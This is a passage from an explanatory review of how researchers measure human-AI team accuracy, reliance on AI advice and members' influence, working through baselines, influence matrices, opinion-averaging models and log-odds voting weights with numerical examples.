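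Córdova and colleagues fixed their exclusion rules in advance, so they couldn't choose them to suit the results. Exclusions can still distort a comparison if one condition loses more groups than another. For instance, if an AI's interruptions drove impatient people away, the remaining AI groups would be unusually cooperative. Karadzhov and colleagues kept 482 online conversations and discarded 160 that were too short, were of poor quality or had too few active participants. Their accuracy figures therefore describe only the groups that had a proper conversation, about three quarters of those online.

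### What to compare the score with

Comparing a team's accuracy with each baseline answers a different question. The table uses the example team from the previous section (three people with 60% accuracy and an AI with 75%). The first row assumes that the people decide on their answer by majority vote before seeing the AI's.

| Comparison point | Example team | What a higher team score would show |
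|---|---|---|
| Same team before seeing the AI | 0.648 | The AI, or a second look at the question, helped |
| Average member | 0.638 | The team did better than following a random member |
| AI alone | 0.750 | The people added something to the AI |
| Best member | 0.750 | The team has synergy |
| At least one member was right | 0.984 | The discussion produced answers that no member started with |

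The AI is the best member of this team, so the third and fourth rows are equal. They would differ if the team included a person who is right 85% of the time. "AI alone" is also ambiguous when a team has two AIs. In the quiz tournament, an AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, but at least one of the two was right 77.6% of the time.

Many studies compare teams with the larger of two averages, one for people working alone and one for the AI, instead of with each team's best member. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an experiment on ordering stock, does this. The larger average can be easier to beat. Suppose half the participants are right 85% of the time, the other half 55%, and the AI 75%. The participants average 70%, so the larger average is the AI's 75%. But if each participant is paired with the AI, the better member scores 85% in half the pairs and 75% in the rest,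 or 80% on average. Pairs that average 78% would beat the larger average but fall short of the 80% average for their better members.

The last two rows of the table can be combined into a single measure. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compares a human-AI pair with "oracle selection", which takes the AI's answer whenever it is correct and the person's answer otherwise. The share of the available gain that a team achieves is then

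(team − best member) / (oracle − best member).

If the example team scores 0.80, with 0.984 as the oracle, its share is 0.05 / 0.234, or 21%. Unlike the five-point gain alone, this share shows how much room for improvement was left. A team can in principle exceed 100% by finding correct answers that none of its members had.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

Accuracy combines two opposite errors, so researchers also count them separately. Over-reliance can only happen when the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, and under-reliance only when the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. The most direct rates divide each error by the number of opportunities to make it:

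over-reliance rate = correct answers given up for the AI's wrong one / questions where the person was right and the AI wrong

under-reliance rate = wrong answers kept despite the AI's correct one / questions where the person was wrong and the AI right

These error rates are closely related to two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines relative self-reliance as the share of the first kind of question that the person ends up getting right, and relative AI reliance as the same share for the second kind. On questions with two options, subtracting each measure from one gives the corresponding error rate.

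Both formulas require the person's private answer, given before they see the AI's advice. They leave out every question on which the person and the AI already agreed, because nobody can tell from an unchanged answer whether the person relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes.

Other researchers use other denominators. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 200 two-option questions. Both are right on 90 and both are wrong on 20. Only the person is right on 30, and the person switches to the AI's wrong answer on 12 of those. Only the AI is right on 60, and the person keeps the wrong answer on 15 of those.

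| What the errors are divided by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for that error | 12/30 = 40.0% | 15/60 = 25.0% |
| All questions where the two first disagreed | 12/90 = 13.3% | 15/90 = 16.7% |
| All questions | 12/200 = 6.0% | 15/200 = 7.5% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong (left) or right (right), counting every wrong final answer | 32/50 = 64.0% | 15/150 = 10.0% |

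This person trusts the AI too much according to the first row and too little according to the second. Both calculations are correct. The person is more likely to give in to a wrong AI than to resist a correct one, but the AI is right more often, so the person has more chances to resist it wrongly. The last row also includes the 20 questions that both the person and the AI got wrong, although the person would have given the same answer without any AI.

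*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), includes all of these approaches except the third. Of the 22 studies they examined, ten judged reliance only by whether the AI and the final answer were correct, as in the last row, and ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues. The formulas in the review's own appendix divide both errors by all initial disagreements. Readers therefore can't compare two published over-reliance rates without checking what the researchers divided by.

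The effect was large in the quiz tournament. Players gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one on 1.7% of the 666 questions they had initially answered correctly. But on 604 of the 666, at least one of their two AIs had given the same correct answer. On the other 62, where neither AI had given the correct answer, the rate was 12.9%.

Researchers also need to report both errors, since the same change can reduce one and increase the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples were better at accepting correct advice but worse at rejecting wrong advice. A combined score can hide this, because when the AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more tends to raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance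 by two to four percentage points. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not measurably differ between correct and wrong advice, so the gain was not evidence that people had become better at telling the two apart.

### Answers from one team are not independent

*Learning to Lie* had 25 teams play 25 rounds each, which produced 625 rounds of data. Treating these as 625 independent observations would overstate the evidence, because a team's rounds are not independent of each other. A team with a strong player will do well in most rounds, and a team that stops trusting its AI in round three may ignore it until the end.

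A standard correction uses the correlation r between two results from the same team. With m results per team, n results carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Even if r is only 0.1, the 625 rounds are worth about 184. For an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error grows from 3.6 percentage points to 6.6, which could easily erase a five-point gain over the best member.

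Teammates' answers in a single round are related too, because the members have just spent several minutes persuading one another. Three people who end a discussion with the same answer are closer to one observation than to three. Córdova and colleagues therefore counted each group's decision once, and accounted for similarities between teammates when comparing individual ratings of the AI. Shao estimated uncertainty by recalculating the result 10,000 times, each time using whole groups drawn at random with repeats allowed. Keeping each group intact preserves the similarities between its members.

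The questions are a sample as well. If every team answers the same 20 questions, two or three on which the AI is weak can affect all the teams, and recruiting more teams won't fix that. In the inventory experiment, the researchers redrew the participants but kept the same three demand scenarios, so their very small p-value applies only to new people facing those scenarios. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people with AI help had beaten both people alone and the AI alone. When the analysis treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, the finding held for two tasks that involved judging the sentiment of texts but not for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

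### The best member is partly lucky

Researchers usually use the highest individual score as the best-member baseline. Suppose three players would each be right 60% of the time in the long run, and each answers the same 25 questions alone. Their scores will vary by chance, and the highest of the three will be about 68% on average. If the team scores 65% on those questions, it appears to do worse than its best member, even though each member's long-run accuracy is only 60%.

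On another 25 questions, we would expect the apparent best player to score 60%, because only skill, not luck, carries over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. More questions reduce the problem, but with 100, the highest score would still average about 64%. Taking the larger of two measured averages has a similar, usually smaller effect. Both errors make the baseline too high and so hide synergy.

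Choosing the weakest players has the opposite effect. The lowest of the three scores would average about 52%. If a researcher gave the lowest scorer an AI assistant for the next 25 questions, the score would be expected to rise by eight points even if the assistant were useless. The researcher could detect this by comparing the player with equally low scorers who received no assistant.

Researchers usually correct the best-member baseline by picking the best member on one half of the questions, comparing that person with the team on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. This keeps luck from inflating the baseline, but when members differ in ability, researchers using a short test will sometimes pick the wrong person, which makes the baseline slightly too low. The AI's accuracy is easier to measure because researchers can run it on thousands of similar questions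 before the experiment.

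## How is each member's influence measured?

Researchers measure influence separately from accuracy because two teams can both score 70%, one by copying its AI on every question and the other by ignoring it. They either ask the members who influenced whom or track how the members' answers change. When they ask, they usually have each member divide 100 chips among everyone on the team, including themselves, according to how much each one affected their answers.

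### The influence matrix

The chip counts form an influence matrix, a table in which each row shows how one member divided the chips. Dividing every entry by 100 makes each row sum to one. For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe might report the following after a few rounds of trivia with an AI.

| Weight given by | To Ana | To Ben | To Chloe | To the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |
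| Ben | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Chloe | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Column average | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 1 |

Each row shows whom a member relied on, and each column shows how much influence a member received. Ana's two human teammates gave her an average weight of 0.30, slightly less than the AI's average of 0.33. Her average matches the AI's only when it includes the 0.40 she gave herself. People tend to favour themselves, so a fair comparison between a person and an AI leaves out the weight people give themselves.

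The AI has a column but no row because people can report how much it influenced them, but researchers don't usually ask the AI how much each person influenced it. The influence points in *Learning to Lie* worked this way. In many experiments the AI's answer is final before it receives anyone else's, so the other members can't influence it. A chatbot that joins the discussion can change its answer, and a researcher could ask it to divide chips too, but its reply might not reflect what changed the answer.

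Chips measure only relative influence. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes influence as a finite resource that people divide between themselves and their peers. If Chloe came to trust everyone on the team more, including herself, her row would stay the same.

### From weights to a joint opinion

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how a group with such weights reaches agreement. Every member replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, using the weights in their own row:

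xᵢ(next) = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

Here xⱼ is member j's current opinion and wᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives member j. The members repeat this averaging with the same weights until their opinions stop changing. Opinions must be numbers so that they can be averaged. If the question is where Einstein was born, for example, an opinion can be the probability that he was born in Ulm.

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) works through a case with three players. If they sit in a row and each listens equally to themselves and to whoever sits next to them, the middle player gives everyone a weight of one third, and the other two split their weight equally between themselves and the middle player. Suppose the left player is certain that the answer is Ulm and the other two are certain that it isn't.

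| Round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Eventually | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 |

They end up agreeing on 0.286, or 2/7. Only the left player started with any belief in Ulm, so 2/7 is the left player's overall weight in the final opinion. The right player's is also 2/7, and the middle player's is 3/7.

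A researcher can find these weights without simulating the rounds. If pⱼ is member j's overall weight, the weights must sum to one and satisfy

pⱼ = p₁w₁ⱼ + p₂w₂ⱼ + … + pₙwₙⱼ.

For the left player, this gives 2/7 × 1/2 + 3/7 × 1/3 = 2/7, as it should. These weights are called the left eigenvector of the matrix. Under this equation, a member gains more influence from the trust of an influential teammate than from the same trust of an uninfluential one. As *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains, an influential person is one whom influential people listen to. The column average counts everyone's trust equally, so it would give the middle player 0.44 instead of 0.43. The difference is small here but can be large when one member dominates.

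Repeated averaging leads to agreement if everyone keeps some weight on their own opinion and at least one member's opinion can reach all the others, directly or through teammates.

If an AI never changes its answer, completing the matrix with a row in which it gives itself a weight of 1 can overstate its influence. Suppose three people each give the AI a weight of only 0.05 and divide the rest among themselves. After one round, the AI's answer makes up 5% of each person's opinion. Each further round replaces another 5% of what remains, so the AI's share passes half after 14 rounds, reaches 90% after 45, and approaches 100%. The AI would therefore be counted as the team's only influential member, even though the people gave it very little weight.

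Researchers can avoid this by stopping after one round, which amounts to using the column averages, or by choosing a model in which people hold on to their first opinions. Askarisichani, Bullo and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive models for human–AI nexus in group decision making*, describe a model of this kind by Friedkin and Johnsen:

xᵢ(next) = (1 − wᵢᵢ) × (weighted average of current opinions) + wᵢᵢ × (i's first opinion)

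The weight members give themselves, wᵢᵢ, now also determines how strongly they return to their first opinion in every round. If each of the three people gives 0.45 to themselves, 0.25 to each of the other two and 0.05 to the AI, the AI's share of their final opinion settles at about 6%, a much more sensible figure for an AI they barely listened to. According to the 2022 review, this is the only such model with predictions confirmed by a sustained line of experiments with people. Friedkin co-wrote the review, so its assessment isn't independent.

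### Thirty-one teams and 100 chips

*Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks* (Askarisichani, Huang and colleagues, 2020) makes the most detailed use of the influence matrix on intellective tasks. In the study, 31 teams of four people answered the same 45 multiple-choice trivia questions about science and technology, history and mythology, and literature and media. Each question had a two-minute limit and followed the standard steps, from private answers to feedback, with discussion by chat.

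After every five questions, each member divided 100 chips among the team's four people, including themselves, to show how much each had influenced the member's final answers so far. Members were instructed to keep all 100 if the discussions had never swayed them, and to give all 100 away if they had abandoned their own approach. Each round produced one matrix of chip allocations per team, so nine rounds in 31 teams produced 279. Teams could also give up points to consult one of four AI agents, but the AIs received no chips, so the matrices cover only influence among the people.

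Members working alone were right about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On average, they spread their chips fairly evenly, keeping slightly more for themselves. By the last round, though, all four members named the same person as most influential in about 74% of teams, and the same two people as equally influential in about 23%. In one team, the members' accuracy was 49%, 70%, 36% and 58%, and the team recognised early on that the member with 70% accuracy was the most influential.

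Across all the teams, a member's influence, measured by the chips received from teammates, correlated with the member's accuracy (r = 0.35) and with the chips the member kept (r = 0.22). Accuracy therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in influence, and chips kept for about 5%. In a regression that included both, a member who was ten percentage points more accurate received about 1.7 more chips from each teammate, and one who kept ten more chips received about 1.1 more. Teams did give more chips to more accurate members, but only a few more.

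Askarisichani and colleagues loosely call self-assigned weight "confidence", but people who keep 60 chips may just not have heard a convincing argument. Chips that people keep can't go to their teammates, so when all the members of a team keep a lot, they have less influence to give one another. This pushes the correlation down, so it slightly understates the relationship. The p-values are only approximate, because the significance tests treated the 124 members as independent even though a chip given to one teammate can't go to another.

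Weaker members' rows were closer to an even split of 25 chips each than those of more accurate members, which shows that weaker members distinguished less sharply between people. The study also concludes that they were worse at recognising experts, but a row can be far from even for other reasons. A member who gave 70 chips to the weakest player would have such a row, and so would an expert who kept most of the chips. Comparing each row with the teammates' actual accuracy would test more directly whether members recognise experts.

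Askarisichani and colleagues tested whether earlier values of one measure helped predict later values of another, to see which changes came first. Accuracy seemed to affect self-assigned weight first, and both then affected influence. Influence affected self-assigned weight more slowly, possibly because members never saw how many chips others had given them. The order is only suggestive because there were just nine observations per person.

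### A model of how influence changes

The same study turned its findings into a formula for predicting the next influence matrix:

new wᵢⱼ = (1 − τ) × old wᵢⱼ + τ × [eᵢeⱼ + (1 − eᵢ)/n]

The first term represents inertia. Members keep part of the weight they gave last time, and τ is the fraction they replace. The study used τ = 0.4, so members kept 60% of the old weight.

The term in brackets is what they replace the rest with. In it, eⱼ is teammate j's perceived expertise, which is j's accuracy so far multiplied by the weight j gives themselves, then divided by the team's total so that the four values sum to one. If two members are equally accurate but one keeps twice as many chips, that member counts as twice as expert. This definition builds the correlation between self-assigned weight and influence into the model.

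The higher member i's own perceived expertise, eᵢ, the more i distinguishes between people. Member i divides a share eᵢ of the new weight according to perceived expertise and splits the remaining share, 1 − eᵢ, equally among all n members. This is how the model represents weaker members' more even rows.

In the team with accuracies of 49%, 70%, 36% and 58%, the members' perceived expertise is 0.23, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.27. If each member starts by giving 25 chips to every member, including themselves, the best member's self-assigned weight rises after one round to 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × (0.33 × 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.25), or about 26 chips. The weakest member then gives the best member about 25.5 chips.

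These changes start tiny and stay small. The four values of perceived expertise average 0.25, so on average three-quarters of the new weight is split evenly. If accuracy never changed, the best member would eventually get between 27 and 29 chips from each row. The model can't explain why a team would keep giving half its chips to one person, though it can predict the next round well if the team did so in the previous round.

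Askarisichani and colleagues compared forecasts of the next matrix with what members then reported. They used mean squared error, which penalises large errors heavily, and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares each row as a set of proportions. On both measures, a lower value means a more accurate forecast.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 25 chips each | 0.0110 | 0.0818 |
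| No change from the last matrix | 0.0073 | 0.0707 |
| Linear model, last matrix only | 0.0061 | 0.0494 |
| Formula above | 0.0058 | 0.0478 |
| Neural network, last matrix and accuracy | 0.0058 | 0.0459 |

The formula's squared error is 47% lower than that of equal weights. If the errors are averages over the 16 entries of the matrix, as their size suggests, the typical error falls from about 10.5 chips to 7.6. But the formula starts from the last matrix, and the equal-weights forecast doesn't. A fairer comparison is with a forecast that the last matrix won't change, which has a typical error of 8.5 chips. The formula's squared error is 21% lower than that forecast's.

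Even that improvement may have little to do with members' accuracy. The linear model in the table comes close to the formula without any information about who answered correctly, and adding accuracy lowers its squared error only from 0.0061 to 0.0059. When the linear model had accuracy but no earlier matrix, it did no better than predicting an average matrix every time (0.0106 for both). A likely explanation is that extreme chip allocations tend to become less extreme in the next round, so any forecast that moves them toward the middle will have lower error. The formula compactly describes how the weights behave, but its low error is weak evidence that members were tracking one another's accuracy.

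The reported weights hardly changed after the fourth round, so any method given the latest matrix could easily predict the next one. Forecasting several rounds ahead from the first matrix was harder, and there the formula had a clearer advantage over assuming no change.

### What people report and what they do

Measuring influence with chips relies on members knowing what influenced them and being willing to say so. Behavioural measures avoid this problem by comparing a person's answers before and after they receive advice.

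For questions with distinct options, the natural measure is answer switching, which is how often a person adopts the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. When a dataset doesn't include people's first answers, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates this rate using a control group that worked without the AI. Suppose 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a question, compared with 25% of the people who saw its advice. The estimated switching rate is (40 − 25)/40, or 37.5%. If disagreement is higher among the people who saw the advice, the estimate is set to zero instead of a negative number. Chance differences in the other direction still count, so an AI that everyone ignored could appear to have a little influence.

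For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person covers:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who forecasts sales of 100, sees an AI recommend 140 and settles on 116 has a weight of advice of 16/40, or 0.40.

Two behavioural measures can give different results for the same people. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found an average weight of advice of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Fitting a single weight to all the forecasts gave 0.55 for each. The average excluded cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast, and limited each ratio to between 0 and 1. The two methods may also emphasise different cases. Suppose a person moves 2 units when the advice is 10 away and 30 units when it is 50 away.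 The ratios are 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. A standard least-squares fit emphasises the larger distance more and gives 0.58. Neither figure is wrong, but someone comparing 0.41 from one study with 0.55 from another might conclude that people trusted the second AI more.

Self-reports and behaviour can disagree for more basic reasons. Suppose Chloe and the AI start with the same answer on four questions out of five, and on the fifth she keeps her own. Her switching rate is zero. But she might honestly give the AI 40 chips because its agreement stopped her from changing her mind on the other four. The quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* suggests that this kind of influence matters. When one of a team's two AIs repeated the team's wrong answer and the other AI was right, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. A count of switches would show no influence from the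 AI that was wrong, though it may well have kept the team from switching. (Those questions may also have had unusually tempting wrong answers.)

A switch is also hard to attribute to one member when several give the same advice. If Ana and the AI both say Ulm and Ben switches to it, his answer doesn't show which of them persuaded him. He can divide his chips between them, but he may not know which of them it was.

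Members in the 31-team experiment divided their chips based on all the questions so far, so they could give a teammate a lot of weight because of one memorable answer. Switching rates count every disagreement equally. They also measure how often a person gives way, whereas chips always add up to 100, so two people could divide their chips identically even if one switched far more often. Experiments cited in the 2020 study offer some reassurance. Becker and colleagues and Almaatouq and colleagues measured self-weight by how little people changed their answers, and also found that it correlated with popularity among teammates.

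People may also be wrong about which partner is an AI. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) followed groups of people and language-model agents through 40 rounds of paired exchanges about how to describe something. It measured how far people's wording moved toward the agents' wording and, separately, how much people thought AI had led the group. People were less willing to adopt suggestions from partners they believed were AI, but this reluctance weakened in groups with a high proportion of agents. Because the reluctance depended on that belief, an agent that people took for a person could influence them without their crediting AI in their reports.

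The same study measured how far the agents moved toward the people, which in effect gives the AI the row it lacks in a chip-based matrix. Because the task had no correct answer, the movements show who changed but not whether the change was an improvement.

### How much influence groups give an AI

The 2022 review by Askarisichani and colleagues summarises an experiment on how groups use AI to answer intellective questions. In *Modeling Human-AI Team Decision Making*, Ye, Bullo and colleagues (2022) gave groups of four people a sequence of questions and access to imperfect AI agents. Members answered individually, discussed the question, and then decided as a group whether to consult an AI and which one. They learned the correct answer after submitting their own. As in the 31-team experiment, members divided chips only among the people. They rated the AIs' accuracy separately, so the influence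 matrix had no row or column for an AI, and the researchers had to study an AI's influence through the groups' decisions.

They tried to predict those decisions with four models. One estimates each member's accuracy from their record and combines the answers as if they were independent. If the model starts with no information about a member, seven correct answers and three wrong ones give an estimated accuracy of 8/12, or 67%. Another model adds up the overall weights, taken from the influence matrix, of the members who support an answer, and uses the sum as the probability that the group chooses it. If the left and right players in the earlier example said Ulm and the middle one said Munich, this model would give Ulm a probability of 4/7.

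The other two models add prospect theory, a psychological theory that people making risky choices feel losses more strongly than equal gains and overreact to small probabilities. These models treat each possible action, such as answering now or consulting a particular AI, as a gamble with points at stake. They predicted the groups' decisions better than the two models without prospect theory. A group may therefore think highly of an AI but not consult it because it dislikes the risk, so a low consultation rate is a poor measure of how much the group trusts the AI's answers.

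People judged one another's accuracy well but had difficulty judging the AIs. They were cautious about consulting the AIs and did not explore the AIs' abilities enough. But once groups consulted an AI, they relied too much on its answer and had trouble weighing a wrong AI answer against a teammate's potentially correct one. The design may partly explain this, because groups could consult an AI when they were unsure, which is when people have the least reason to resist its answer.

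Teams in the quiz tournament, which had up to three people, were similarly willing to follow an AI. When they had no answer of their own or weren't confident in it, which was about half the time, they adopted an AI's answer in 96.3% of cases. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases, so following it was usually sensible. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AIs' answers, but this figure makes the AIs look more influential than they were, because the people had often given the same answer before seeing the AIs' answers.

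An AI's influence depended heavily on whether the other AI agreed with it, which a single weight per AI can't capture. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, but when the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one was right. An experienced trivia player coded video recordings of the discussions and found that, when deciding about revising an answer, teams cited agreement with an AI in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, explanations in 4.4% and confidence scores in 2.2%.

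The quiz players were also better at judging AIs than the groups in the 2022 review. Teams chose their AIs before each round, and in the in-person tournament the order of their choices correlated with the points the AIs earned (0.76, with only eight AIs to rank). When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one more often as the tournament went on, rising from 27% to 75% of cases. The quiz players may have judged better because they could watch the AIs answer questions throughout the game without risking anything, whereas the earlier groups had to take a risk to learn anything about an AI.

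Teams could also mute an AI to stop it from buzzing on questions where the first player to buzz answered for the whole team. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points this way than they would have with their AIs unmuted. A muted AI still offered suggestions on the questions that the team discussed, so it could still influence those answers.

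## How should influence be divided to get the most correct answers?

If a team knew how accurate each member was, it could calculate how much influence each one should have. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) solves this problem for questions with two options. One of its examples is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments, who share a goal but may differ in how well they identify the right course. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the same solution and also examines what changes when members' mistakes are related.

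### Log-odds weights

Suppose a team must choose between Ulm and Munich, and each is equally likely to be correct before anyone answers. A person who is right 60% of the time says Ulm. That person would say Ulm with probability 0.6 if it were correct and 0.4 if it were not, so the answer multiplies the odds on Ulm by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The same answer from an AI that is right 75% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.25, or 3. If the members' errors are independent, the team can multiply the odds by the factor for each member who says Ulm and divide by the factor for each member who says Munich.

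Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each member then has a voting weight of

w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the member's accuracy, and the team picks the option with the larger total.

In the example team, each of the three people has a weight of 0.41 and the AI has 1.10. If two people disagree with the AI and the third person, they lose by 0.81 to 1.50, but if all three people disagree with the AI, they win by 1.22 to 1.10. The best rule is therefore to follow the AI unless all three people disagree with it. This is the same as a majority vote in which the AI settles ties, so it scores the same 0.756. Out of 100 chips, each person should get 17.5 and the AI 47.5.

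When all three people agree on an answer and the AI disagrees, they are only slightly more likely to be right than the AI. Their combined odds are 1.5³, or 3.375, against the AI's 3, so they are right in 53% of these cases. Once the AI's accuracy passes 3.375/4.375, or about 0.771, its odds exceed theirs and their votes can no longer change the answer. A team near this threshold loses little by misjudging the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right 80% of the time and three unanimous people still overruled it, the team would score 0.792 instead of the 0.80 it would get by following the AI.

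A member's weight depends only on that member's own accuracy, but how much power that weight gives depends on the other members' weights. Shapley and Grofman describe a group whose members are right 70%, 60% and 55% of the time. The best member outweighs the other two together and should decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority, which is right 71.9% of the time. The 60% member then has as much power as each of the others, even though that member's accuracy hasn't changed.

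In another of their examples, two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. An equal vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong member alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because the two strong members decide the answer whenever they agree, and the other three only break ties between them.

In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan use the weights to decide whether a group that votes by simple majority should grow. Adding two people improves an odd-numbered group if their combined weight exceeds the weight of the group's best member. For example, two people who are right 60% and 65% of the time would improve a group whose members are all right 70% of the time, even though they would lower its average accuracy.

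On two-option questions, the formula gives a negative weight to any member who is right less than half the time, because that member's answer is evidence for the other option. Chips can't represent a negative weight, since the fewest a member can receive is zero.

### More options make agreement more informative

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) extends the weights to questions with K options. If a member who answers incorrectly is equally likely to pick any wrong option, the weight becomes ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). With four options, each person in the example team has a weight of 1.50 and the AI has 2.20. Two people who agree now outweigh the AI, unless the third person chooses the AI's answer. Two people answering independently rarely pick the same one of the three wrong answers, so their agreement is strong evidence.

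With the same individual accuracies as before, the team would score 0.839 on four-option questions, nine percentage points above the AI alone. The gain on two-option questions was less than one point. A unanimous vote by the people could still overrule the AI until the AI's accuracy reached 96.8%. But these figures assume that no wrong option is especially tempting. If most people who don't know Einstein's birthplace guess Munich, two people agreeing on Munich is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

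### Two members and their disagreements

Fixed weights can't make a two-member team more accurate than its better member. The member with the larger weight decides every disagreement, so the pair is exactly as accurate as that member. If the pair settles disagreements by coin toss, its accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies, as Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show.

Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 90%, with independent errors. They are both right on 54% of questions and both wrong on 4%. Only the AI is right on 36%, and only the person is right on 6%. The pair scores 90% by always following the AI. To do better, it must pick the right answer in more than 36/42, or about 86%, of its disagreements. Even if it picked the right answer in every disagreement, it would score only 96%.

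*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the 6% the opportunity and the 36% the risk. A pair that chooses between its members' answers can outperform its better member by at most the smaller of these two figures. Here the opportunity is smaller because the AI is more accurate.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove an equivalent condition that is easier to check. If the AI is more accurate than the person and the pair keeps any answer they agree on, the pair beats the AI if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling it. The person in the example is right in only one of seven disagreements, so they must overrule the AI very selectively.

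In one of the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, 12 radiologists judged knee scans with help from a simulated AI. They kept their own answer 440 times when the AI disagreed, and were right in 202 of those cases (46%). Their accuracy was 76% unaided and 77% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 80%. The AI was also more accurate than the doctors in three other datasets, and in each of those the doctors' overrides were wrong more often than right.

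### What confidence has to reveal

A person can overrule an AI selectively only if something, most obviously the person's confidence, distinguishes the questions on which the person is more likely to be right. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 60%, and that the person knows the answer to 20% of the questions and guesses on the rest. If the person can tell knowing from guessing and overrules the AI only when certain, the pair scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 92%. That is two points above the AI, out of a possible gain of six. The other four points come from questions on which the person guessed correctly and the AI was wrong, and an honest report of confidence would not identify those questions.

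If a person and an AI make independent errors, the person's answer should override the AI's only when the person is more likely to be right on that question. Being more accurate than usual when confident isn't enough. Suppose the person is usually right 60% of the time, but 85% of the time when confident. Using those confident answers to overrule an AI that is right 90% of the time would still lower the team's accuracy.

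The AI's confidence can help in the same way. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) considers a person who either accepts an AI's answer or solves the problem alone. If solving it takes no effort, the person should accept an answer only when the AI's confidence in it is at least as high as the person's own accuracy. Effort lowers this threshold. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a mistake loses one, and the effort of solving the problem loses half a point. The threshold for someone who is right 60% of the time then falls to 35%. On a two-option question, an AI's confidence in its chosen answer is at least 50%, so this person should always accept it.

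If effort is ignored, a less accurate AI can make a team more accurate. An AI that reliably answers 76% of two-option questions correctly and guesses on the others has an accuracy of 88%. If it flags its guesses and a person answers those questions with 60% accuracy, the pair scores 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.6, or 90.4%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time but equally confident in every answer, the same person would have no way to improve on 90%.

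In practice, confidence has been too weak a guide for choosing between human and AI answers. Shi and colleagues collected 416 people's answers to 3,957 questions on tasks such as spotting deception or checking facts. They compared the majority answers of small groups with those of AI models, then tried many ways of using confidence to choose between the two. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, the chosen answers scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, even though the researchers picked the best-performing selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

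The confidence scores were somewhat informative. A randomly chosen correct answer from Anthropic's Sonnet model had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure was 68% for Google's Gemini and 64% for the level of agreement within the human groups. When scores overlap this much, the wrong side in a disagreement often has the higher score.

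People may also act on their own confidence in a way that wastes the AI's help. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) describes a model of a person who ignores the AI when confident. When unsure, the person in the model follows the AI with a probability equal to how often it agreed with their confident answers.

Suppose this person is confident on half the questions and right on 80% of those, and guesses on the rest. An independent AI that is right 90% of the time would contradict 26% of the confident answers, so the person would follow it on only 74% of the unsure questions, and the pair would score 79.8%. An AI that repeated the person's confident answers and was right on 90% of the rest would be only 85% accurate, but the person would always follow it when unsure, and the pair would score 85%. Both pairs would do worse than the more accurate AI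 alone. Real trust surely depends on more than agreement, but the model shows how an AI could lose influence by being right when a confident person is wrong.

### When members make the same mistakes

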